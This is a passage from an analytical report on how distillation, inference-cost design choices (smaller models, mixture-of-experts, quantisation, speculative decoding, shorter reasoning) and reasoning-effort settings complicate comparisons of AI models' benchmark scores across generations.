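| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The student did better on all four tests, by 25.6 points on AIME and by 2.7 on MATH-500, another mathematics test. The model trained with reinforcement learning roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, so it was not an especially weak comparison. Evidently, a 32B model can learn abilities through distillation that 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning did not develop. But the experiment does not show that distillation is cheaper overall, because DeepSeek first had to apply reinforcement learning to a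 base model of 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as large, to generate the samples.

Alibaba ran a similar comparison for its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), starting from an 8B model that had already been trained on text written by a teacher model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Having the teacher score the student's own attempts instead raised it to 74.4% from the same starting point and took 1,800 GPU hours, which clearly excludes the time spent training the teacher. The gap was only two points on GPQA Diamond, where reinforcement learning reached 61.3% and teacher scoring reached 63.3%.

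Alibaba also measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. That share stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation. The contest has 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem, which is weak evidence that only distillation added new abilities.

The 1.5B student attracted attention because it beat GPT-4o on AIME, with 28.9% against 9.3%. DeepSeek called it remarkable that such a small model outperformed "the best closed-source models". The student also scored higher on MATH-500 and on Codeforces, a rating for competitive programming. But GPT-4o was 16 points ahead on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, so the claim holds only for some kinds of problem.

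Part of the student's advantage probably comes from writing long solutions. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711 tokens. Extra tokens alone did not close the gap. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per AIME problem from GPT-4o and took the most common one, GPT-4o still scored only 13.4%. The student learned to use tokens productively on mathematics, which did not make it a better model than GPT-4o in general.

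### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question more systematically, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text, using a loss for which lower is better, and fitted an equation of this form:

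L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's number of parameters, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The factor g grows as the teacher becomes stronger relative to what the student could have achieved without it. (They used a temperature of 1 throughout, having found that it produced the best students.)

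A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, because it is harder for the student to imitate. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Distilling a small model from the strongest available flagship may therefore give a poorer result than using a weaker teacher, and a stronger flagship in the next generation does not guarantee a stronger student.

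How distillation compares with ordinary training depends on whether the compute used to train the teacher is counted. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation produces the better student up to a certain amount of compute, and this threshold rises with the student's size. With enough compute or data, ordinary training matches distillation and can then surpass it, because the model is not limited by a teacher's imperfections. If the compute budget must also cover training a teacher for only one student, ordinary training always produces the better model.

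A company that sells a flagship and several cheaper models is well placed to use distillation, because it needs the teacher anyway. It is less clear whether the thresholds apply to reasoning models. Busbridge and colleagues studied pretraining, where ordinary text is plentiful, and they predicted loss, not benchmark scores. DeepSeek's students learned from long worked solutions, and there is far less human-written text of that kind. Their large gains on AIME are therefore compatible with the finding that ordinary training eventually outperforms distillation.

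### The teacher's compute and the teacher's date

The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × N × D, covers only the student. With the same approximations, a fuller account has three terms:

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher to produce outputs for the student, and the third is the teacher's own training, with N_T parameters and D_T tokens. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact version of this formula, in which either of the last two terms can be left out. For example, they leave out the teacher's training when the teacher already exists.

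Estimates of the compute needed to make a distilled model depend heavily on whether they include the training of its base model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) calculates that creating a distilled 8B model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training an ordinary one. It puts the ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10^24 operations, and the distilled model, a later DeepSeek student built on Qwen3-8B, at 8.5 × 10^20. If the base model's training is included, the distilled model takes about 0.05% more compute than the ordinary one, before counting any of the teacher's training. The figure of 2,000 fairly describes what a firm saves by adapting a free model that someone else has trained, but it is a poor measure of the compute needed to produce the capability.

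Thinking Machines Lab avoids this problem by listing the teacher's and the student's compute separately. It estimates that scoring a student's own attempts is about nine times as efficient as training on more teacher-written text if that text already exists, and about 30 times as efficient if the teacher must first generate it. Both figures depend on an extrapolation of how much text would be needed.

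An analysis that relates benchmark scores to 6 × N × D will make a distilled student's training methods look unusually good, because the student's score is partly due to the teacher's compute. Leaving distilled models out of estimates of progress would help, if the analyst can identify them. Distillation also links the tiers of a generation, so if a new flagship improves and its students improve with it, the students' gains are not independent evidence that the developer's methods got better.

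Release dates raise a similar difficulty, because a student model can be released before its teacher. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it stated in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that Maverick was distilled from Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, about 17 times as many as Maverick. According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. A table of released models therefore includes Maverick but omits the larger model that helped train it.

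Conversely, older abilities can appear under a new date. Google's documentation describes Gemini 3 Flash as built on the "reasoning foundation" of Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a month earlier (*Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, 2025). It then describes each later Flash model as "based on" the one before (*Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026; *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026; *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026; *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in September 2026, but its lineage goes back to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. "Based on" might mean distillation, further training of the same parameters or something else. In each case, the September model's score reflects both new work and work that is ten months older or more.

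### Where small models keep up and where they fall behind

In DeepSeek's figures, the apparent loss from distillation varies widely by test. The 1.5B student is 13 points behind its teacher on MATH-500, 38 on GPQA Diamond, 49 on LiveCodeBench and 51 on AIME. The GPQA Diamond gap understates the difference because guessing on its four-option questions yields 25%, and the student scores only about nine points above that.

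OpenAI's current practice is harder to interpret because its announcement of GPT-5.4 mini does not describe the model as distilled. The scores still show how the gap between model tiers varies. The first four rows below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, and the last from The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano*.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gap in points | Extra errors by mini |
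|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 57.7% | 54.4% | 3.3 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 60.0% | 15.1 | 61% |
| Toolathlon (tasks with many tools) | 54.6% | 42.9% | 11.7 | 26% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.0% | 88.0% | 5.0 | 71% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 75.0% | 72.1% | 2.9 | 12% |

The Decoder concludes from the programming and computer-use scores that the mini model nearly matches the full GPT-5.4. The Terminal-Bench scores support the opposite conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, the mini model gives 12 wrong answers per hundred and GPT-5.4 gives seven, so a gap of only five points means about 70 percent more wrong answers.

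Students are probably weak at factual recall, partly because of how they learn. When a teacher scores a student's own attempts, training can only strengthen tokens that the student sometimes writes. If the student never produces "Canberra", the teacher has nothing to reward. Thinking Machines ran into this limit when teaching a model about internal company documents, and had to train it on the documents first. Training on text written by the teacher avoids this limit, but Thinking Machines, citing earlier research, warns that students can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. The GPQA scores are consistent with weak recall, although those questions also require reasoning.

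A student model's score on the kind of problem it trained on can be a misleading guide to its performance on unfamiliar tasks. Shirgaonkar and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, after learning from Llama 3.1 405B, matched or passed their teacher on some datasets. But the students had trained on questions from those same datasets, and the teacher was given no worked examples in the comparison. The result supports using a small model for a narrow, known task. LiveCodeBench is a better guide to performance on new problems, because DeepSeek tested its models on coding questions from August 2024 to January 2025, which the base models are unlikely to have seen. The 1.5B student answered about a quarter as many correctly as its teacher, R1, and the 32B student answered 87% as many.

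Task length alone doesn't determine whether a smaller model falls behind. If small mistakes accumulate, students should struggle with long tasks, and the Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon gaps fit that explanation. The OSWorld score does not, since operating a computer also takes many steps. Google's models are another counterexample. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro on Toolathlon, the test on which OpenAI's mini model was 12 points behind. Flash came out a month after Pro, however, and may have had better training for such work.

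### Disclosure and detection

Google states that some of its earlier models use distillation, namely the Gemini 2.5 models of "Flash size and below" and the Gemini 1.5 series. Meta has disclosed the teacher of Llama 4, and DeepSeek put "Distill" in the names of the models it distilled from R1. Alibaba describes its distillation method for Qwen3 in detail. Nathan Lambert, who writes about the training of language models, gives Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as further examples in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the larger of the two V4 models, so developers may use distillation for their top models too.

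The public descriptions of many other models don't make clear whether they were distilled. OpenAI's page for *GPT-5.4 mini* calls it "a faster, more efficient model" that brings the strengths of GPT-5.4 to high-volume work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Either description would fit a distilled model, but a developer can also make a small model by ordinary training or by removing parts of a large one. For the same reason, "mini" or "Flash" in a name doesn't establish that a model was distilled.

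Explicit denials of distillation are rare. Anthropic's chief executive denied rumours that a larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. This matters because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the two models that fix the ECI scale. His statement doesn't cover later Sonnet or Haiku models.

When developers don't disclose whether they distilled a model, researchers can look for signs of it in the model's answers. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, looked for models that contradict themselves about their identity, such as one claiming that another company made it, and for close similarity between a model's responses and those of other models. They found high degrees of distillation in most well-known models, but not in Claude, Doubao or Gemini. Base models,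 which have not yet been trained as assistants, showed higher degrees than finished ones.

Gemini's low result shows a serious limit of the method, given Google's statements about its smaller models. A student trained by a teacher in the same family is unlikely to name the wrong company, so the first test is of little use for comparing tiers. Similar answers are also ambiguous, because two models may have learned from the same public text, including chatbot conversations posted online. The difference between base and finished models suggests that later training can hide some of the signs of distillation. Lee and colleagues' scores are better evidence of resemblance between companies' models than of how any particular model gained its abilities.

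### Is distillation becoming less important?

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that distillation's contribution is shrinking. He was responding to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation was becoming more important and took place during reinforcement learning. In Lambert's account, Chinese developers mainly use text from stronger models at an early stage, to give a model its first examples of how to reason. These datasets contain on the order of a million prompts. A long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning follows. Because developers have greatly expanded the reinforcement learning, the first stage now accounts for a smaller share of the final performance.

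He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open projects have struggled to switch to stronger ones. Other evidence supports this. Thinking Machines got slightly better results teaching an 8B student with another 8B model than with a 32B one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the teacher and student must have compatible patterns of reasoning, and the teacher must offer abilities that are new to the student. A teacher can score higher on benchmarks without meeting either condition.

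The first arguments against Lambert's view are exceptions he makes himself. He expects distillation to remain very useful when a model enters a new domain, and cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. He also notes that developers increasingly use several teachers to score a student's own attempts, instead of relying on reinforcement learning alone, and his textbook describes a "resurgence" of interest in teacher-student distillation. In Alibaba's experiment, having a teacher score the student's attempts beat reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, so more training after the first stage can mean more distillation.

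Much of the disagreement is about which kinds of distillation to count. Lambert's argument is strongest for text that one company collects from another's model, and he gives no measurement of how the share of such text has changed. A company that distils its own flagship can use the teacher's full output probabilities and have the teacher score as many attempts as the budget allows. Even if copying from rivals matters less each year, a Flash or mini model could be learning more from its own company's flagship than before.

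## Design for cheap and fast inference

A company that sells access to a model pays once to train it and again for every request. The most capable model it can train on a given budget may therefore be too expensive or too slow to run commercially. A developer can save money by choosing a different size or architecture before training, by changing how it runs the finished model, or by training the model to write less. Some of these choices leave the model's answers unchanged, but others can make a new model score lower than it otherwise would, even when the developer's methods have improved.

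### Lifetime cost

For a model with N parameters, the operations for training and inference add up over its lifetime to about

C = 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_served

D_train is the number of training tokens, and D_served is the number of tokens the model reads and writes for users. A smaller N lowers both terms, while a larger D_train raises only the first. A developer can therefore train a smaller model on more text until it is as good as a larger one, and make up for the extra training compute by using less compute to serve users.

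Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated when this pays off. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, which predicts a model's loss on unseen text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Developers can use the law to find the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A common rule of thumb based on the law is 20 training tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the lowest lifetime cost.

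In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with more training, and using it reduces the total compute for training and inference by 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 17%.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | about 0.6 trillion | about 1.3 trillion |
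| Operations for training | 4.8 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Operations for serving 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total | 10.0 × 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^22 |

The smaller model takes about 0.7 × 10^22 more operations to train but 1.2 × 10^10 fewer for each token served, so it uses less compute in total after serving roughly 600 billion tokens. A developer who expects to serve fewer tokens than that should train the larger model, but has to guess the demand before training starts.

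Counting operations understates the incentive to build smaller models. A model generates its output one token at a time, which can leave a chip working at about 1% of its capacity, compared with 40–60% in training. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a conventionally trained 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens needs only 1.3% more operations than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

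A smaller model is not always faster, however. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that some small models respond more slowly than larger ones, and adds a term for the model's shape to the scaling law. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so a narrow model with many layers can be slower than a wide one with few.

### Training small models for longer

The calculation above works only if small models keep improving with far more data than usual. To check this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at up to 1,000 for the others, but more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary training runs predicts.

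This affects comparisons between generations even when model size is fixed. Meta trained LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. In Epoch AI's table, they score 96.0, 98.4 and 116.3. Llama 3 8B is nearly the same size as Llama 2 7B but used more than eight times as much training compute, so its higher score may not reflect better methods alone. Sardana and colleagues warn that using the Chinchilla law to explain such a gain would attribute too much of it to the extra data and too little to everything else that changed.

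The case for small models is stronger when users can run several attempts at each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same inference compute, so smaller models got more attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With equal training compute, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 attempts solved 49.9% of the problems in LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, while the best conventionally trained model, with 455 million parameters and about two attempts, solved 27.3%. The small models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, though on some of them both scores were below 2%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The scoring method suits work where a user can easily check which attempt is right, such as code with tests. After fine-tuning, the small models still scored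 higher on all three tasks that Roberts and colleagues retested, although the ideal amount of extra training was somewhat lower.

Longer training makes up for missing parameters better in some subjects than in others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known university. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research puts storage capacity at roughly two to four bits per parameter. Among open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Li detected no effect of release date after controlling for size.

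Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran Li's analysis and criticised much of it, but this result held in every check they made. Developers trained small models on far more data over the same years, apparently with little benefit to this kind of recall. A new small model can therefore match an old large one on reasoning tests and still do worse on rare facts.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few experts for each token. The number of parameters used for each token, called active parameters, determines the computation per token, while the total number determines how much memory the model needs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, so it needs about 34 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size, which uses every parameter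 for every token, would need about 23 times as many.

Li found that total parameters predicted factual recall better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so the unused experts apparently help, at least with facts. The overall difference between two sizes of this design seems modest. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, scores 3.2 points below Qwen 3.5 Plus.

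This technique clearly affects a model's answers, but nobody can say by how much for a given commercial model, because the developer chooses the architecture before training and there is no original version to compare with. The technique also makes "a model of the same size" ambiguous. Two models with the same number of active parameters need about the same computation to train on a given text, but one may be able to store ten times as much as the other.

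### How frontier models shrank after GPT-4

By late 2024, the incentive to build smaller models was affecting even the leading ones. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that the leading models had roughly a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4. He put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o at about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion.

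OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil then modelled how fast and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. After allowing for OpenAI's profit margin, Erdil found that GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4.

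He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A vendor that accepts a thinner margin or writes better software would appear to have a smaller model. Open models gave independent support, because Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

Erdil gave four reasons for the change. Demand surged after ChatGPT, so inference became a larger share of costs, which encouraged longer training and distillation. Developers had also switched from an earlier scaling law that favoured larger models to the Chinchilla law. Reasoning models write many hidden tokens per answer, so each token had to become cheaper and faster. Finally, developers had begun to spend compute on generating better training data instead of on larger models.

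Because flagship models shrank during this period, comparing their scores is a misleading way to measure how much methods improved. GPT-4o scores only 2.6 ECI points above the GPT-4 released fourteen months earlier, and their intervals overlap. If Erdil's estimate is right, GPT-4o has about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, so the 2.6-point gain greatly understates the improvement in methods.

He did not expect the trend to last. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that.

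Nobody outside the companies can yet confirm the first forecast. The largest open model in Li's study has 1.6 trillion parameters, close to Erdil's figure for GPT-4. For closed models, Li estimated size from scores on the factual-recall test. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that Li's code raised the scores of small models, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they still considered unreliable.

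One of these estimates is five times GPT-4's supposed size, and the other is slightly below GPT-4's supposed size. Li's revised paper gives ranges of about a factor of three in either direction and concludes that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open one. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic uses. Erdil's forecast is plausible on this evidence, but comparisons across generations cannot yet correct for model size.

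### Attention and caching

The remaining savings come mostly from how a model handles each request. To produce a token, a model uses attention, a calculation that weighs all the earlier tokens by their relevance. It stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Caching does not change the answer, apart from tiny rounding differences.

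A vendor can also keep the cache for a long prompt that many requests share, which likewise doesn't change the answers. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI extended the lifetime of such caches from a few minutes to 24 hours, and it charges 90% less for cached input tokens.

Caches take up a lot of memory. A hypothetical model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes each, would need 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 bytes per token, or about half a megabyte. The cache for a 100,000-token text would take up about 52 gigabytes. If every four heads shared one set of keys and values, the cache would shrink to about 13 gigabytes.

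Sharing heads in this way and restricting attention to part of the text both change the model's calculations. Developers usually make these changes before or during training, so again there may be no unchanged model to compare with. A vendor can also delete parts of a finished model's cache. This is an approximation, and any harm is most likely on long documents, where the deleted part may contain information needed for the answer.

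### Speculative decoding

Reading a model's parameters from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic for one token, so a chip can check several tokens in little more time than it takes to generate one. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small draft model propose a few tokens, after which the full model computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass.

For each proposed token, let p be the full model's probability and q the draft model's. The system accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q), the amount by which the full model's probability for each candidate exceeds the draft model's.

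The example from the distillation section shows why this rule is exact. Suppose the full model gives "Canberra" 86.7%, "Sydney" 11.7% and "Tuesday" 1.6%, and the draft model gives them 78.7%, 10.7% and 10.7%. The system always accepts "Canberra" and "Sydney", because the full model gives both a higher probability than the draft model does. It accepts "Tuesday" only 15% of the time, which reduces its probability to 1.6%. The other 9.1% are rejections, which the system replaces with "Canberra" (8.0 points) or "Sydney" (1.1 points). The final probabilities therefore match the full model's. A worse draft model would cause more rejections and save less time, but it would not change these probabilities.

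Some vendors and researchers use relaxed rules that accept more of the draft tokens. These are faster, but they give up the guarantee.

### Quantisation, pruning and skipped layers

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes every logit slightly, so it can change which token the model outputs.

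Pruning permanently removes parameters, attention heads or whole layers, and developers often train the model further to recover lost performance. A related technique, early exit, keeps all the layers but skips the later ones for some tokens. Both techniques can change the model's answers.

The usual tests don't reliably show how much harm these methods do. Benchmark accuracy can stay the same while many answers change from right to wrong, because others change from wrong to right. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, can even improve when a damaged model starts repeating itself, because repetition is easy to predict.

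### Measuring the loss in quality

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, September 2026) compared several of these techniques on the same prompts, using Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. The 220 prompts covered English prose, Chinese prose, short programs, simple arithmetic problems, and harder problems with checkable answers. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each response from 1 to 7 without being told which version had written it.

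Kaplan had the unmodified model answer each prompt twice and compared each optimised version's rating with the average rating of those two answers. The two answers come from the same distribution, so their ratings should differ by zero on average, and the spread of the differences shows how much ratings vary by chance. Exact speculative decoding served as a second check. It shouldn't affect ratings either, so a clear loss would point to a software fault. Kaplan decided in advance to treat a version as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its change in rating lay entirely within 0.3 points of zero.

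| Change to the model | Rating change, Qwen | Rating change, Llama | Harder maths problems solved by Qwen, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run against first) | −0.05 | +0.09 | 15, against 19 |
| Exact speculative decoding | +0.05 | −0.14 | 18 |
| Relaxed speculative decoding | −0.02 | −0.10 | 18 |
| 4-bit quantisation | +0.01 | −0.10 | 18 |
| 3-bit quantisation | −0.70 | −1.84 | 12 |
| Early exit, cache partly recomputed | −1.07 | not tested | 6 |
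| Early exit, no recomputation | −1.67 | not tested | 4 |

The first four rows all count as equivalent. The loss at 3 bits was real and varied widely by subject. Qwen lost 0.09 points on simple arithmetic, 0.46 on English prose, 0.91 on Chinese and 1.11 on the harder problems. Llama lost most on programming, at 3.11 points. A benchmark of simple arithmetic would have shown almost none of the loss, partly because the unmodified Qwen already had top marks on every problem.

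Relaxed speculative decoding did well here with a draft model that was a 4-bit copy of the full model and agreed with it about 95% of the time. A weaker draft model could do more harm. The early-exit results come closest in the study to testing pruning, but they probably make it look worse than it is, because Qwen ran only 15 of its 28 layers without any retraining beyond a fitted repair to its cache.

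Exact speculative decoding showed a small loss on Llama, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The proof that the method is exact assumes exact arithmetic and faultless software, so this result does not contradict it. Chips round numbers differently when they process tokens in batches, but Kaplan could not establish whether this caused the loss.

The study also shows how easily chance can look like a change in quality. When the unmodified Qwen attempted the 40 harder problems twice, it reached the same outcome on only 31. Someone who ran each version once could have reported a drop from 19 solved problems to 15 even though the model had not changed.

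Kaplan expects larger models to tolerate low precision better, so these losses will not be the same size in a flagship model. The 3-bit results also come from one simple quantisation method, and a more careful one might do better. The findings still give no reason to assume that cheap serving explains a small gap between generations, since a well-made 4-bit version may be indistinguishable from the original. A large gap confined to mathematics or code would give more reason to suspect cheap serving.

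### Shorter reasoning, and the case of GPT-5.1

A developer can also reduce inference costs by training a model to reason more briefly. This changes the model's answers because it has less working to build on, but the effect depends on whether the missing tokens were useful. The best-known example is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, three months after GPT-5.

*AVDA* (Bulut, DePaolis et al., 2026) tested how well models write detection rules, the programs that look for signs of an attack in a company's security data. It scored 92 generated rules per setup by their similarity to rules that Microsoft's engineers had written. GPT-5.1's best score was 0.575, compared with 0.578 for GPT-5. Bulut and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to OpenAI putting speed and cost ahead of capability in GPT-5.1.

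OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the source they cite for this, mainly reports safety tests. It mentions that GPT-5.1 Thinking adapts its thinking time more precisely to each question, but contains nothing about sacrificing capability for speed.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers* (2025) confirms that speed was a goal. It describes a model that "balances intelligence and speed" and states that OpenAI "overhauled the way we trained it to think" to make it faster. In its example, GPT-5 used about 250 tokens to answer a simple question about a software command, and GPT-5.1 used about 50. But OpenAI also says that GPT-5.1 keeps working on difficult tasks and that its speed on simple tasks does not make it worse at hard ones. OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying such a trade-off, but it is wrong to claim that it admitted one.

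OpenAI's own scores, with both models at high reasoning effort, don't show a general decline either. GPT-5.1 is ahead on five of nine benchmarks, behind on three and level on one. It gained 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost 3.2 on a test of retail customer service. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* interprets GPT-5.1 more simply, as a fine-tuning update with mostly unchanged results.

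The gap of 0.003 is also a comparison of different settings. GPT-5.1 got its best score at high effort and GPT-5 at medium.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.578 | 0.547 | −0.031 |
| High | 0.545 | 0.575 | +0.030 |

At equal effort, GPT-5.1 is either worse or better by ten times the reported gap of 0.003, and even these differences may be noise. Scores in this part of the study had a standard deviation of 0.18, so an average over 92 tasks has a standard error of about 0.019. If the errors were independent, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.027, which is about nine times the reported gap and only slightly smaller than the gaps at equal effort. Both models worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Bulut and colleagues cite two other studies in which GPT-5.1 trails slightly,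 which is some evidence of a real deficit, but not of its cause.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 also score about the same on the ECI, at 149.6 and 150.0. The interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 148.5 to 150.8, so it could be about a point and a half worse than GPT-5 or nearly a point better, and the gap between their scores is too small to need an explanation.

GPT-5.1's lack of improvement may need an explanation. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points per year, three months would bring nearly four points, but GPT-5.1 brought none. Training for speed could explain this, but so could a minor update, since progress comes in uneven steps and GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points only four weeks later. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and its predecessor at equal numbers of reasoning tokens. If GPT-5.1 did better at every budget, OpenAI would have improved the model and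 used the improvement to make it faster instead of more accurate.

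## Reasoning effort and test setup: one model, many scores

Testing GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at several reasoning lengths would give each model a curve of score against tokens. Every reasoning model has a curve like this, and a published benchmark score is one point on it. Comparing two models by one point each can mislead, because the gap between their curves may widen at other reasoning lengths, or the curves may even cross.

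Suppose an older model scores 40% with 10,000 tokens per task and gains 5 points each time the budget grows tenfold. A newer model scores 30% with the same budget but gains 15 points with each tenfold increase.

| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| 100,000 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| 1 million | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 10 million | 55% | 75% | +20 |

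The curves cross at 100,000 tokens. A tester with a smaller budget would correctly measure a decline, and one with a much larger budget would correctly measure a large improvement. Unequal budgets distort the comparison further. If the older model had 10 million tokens and the newer one 100,000, the newer model would appear 10 points worse.

### What an effort setting changes

Testers can control how much computation a model uses in several ways. Many vendors offer a reasoning effort setting. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), this setting has three levels in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and changes how long the model's reasoning can be. Testers can also limit the length of each answer, limit the total tokens for a task (including everything the model reads), or allow more attempts.

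More reasoning effort usually raises scores, but the gain varies widely between models. *Chartography* (2026), which tests how well models read professional charts, compared a default and a higher effort setting for 12 model families. Eleven scored better at the higher setting, and the median gain across all twelve was 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 gained 15.5 points, and Grok 4.5 lost 0.6.

At extra-high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 29.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 31.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Raising GPT-5.4's effort from its default to extra-high changed its score about eleven times as much as moving to GPT-5.5 did. Comparing GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort with GPT-5.4 at its default would have shown a gain of about 17 points, nearly all of it due to the effort setting.

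Extra reasoning doesn't help if the model keeps building on an early mistake. In *Chartography*, models that reasoned for longer often kept drawing conclusions from a misread value without looking at the chart again.

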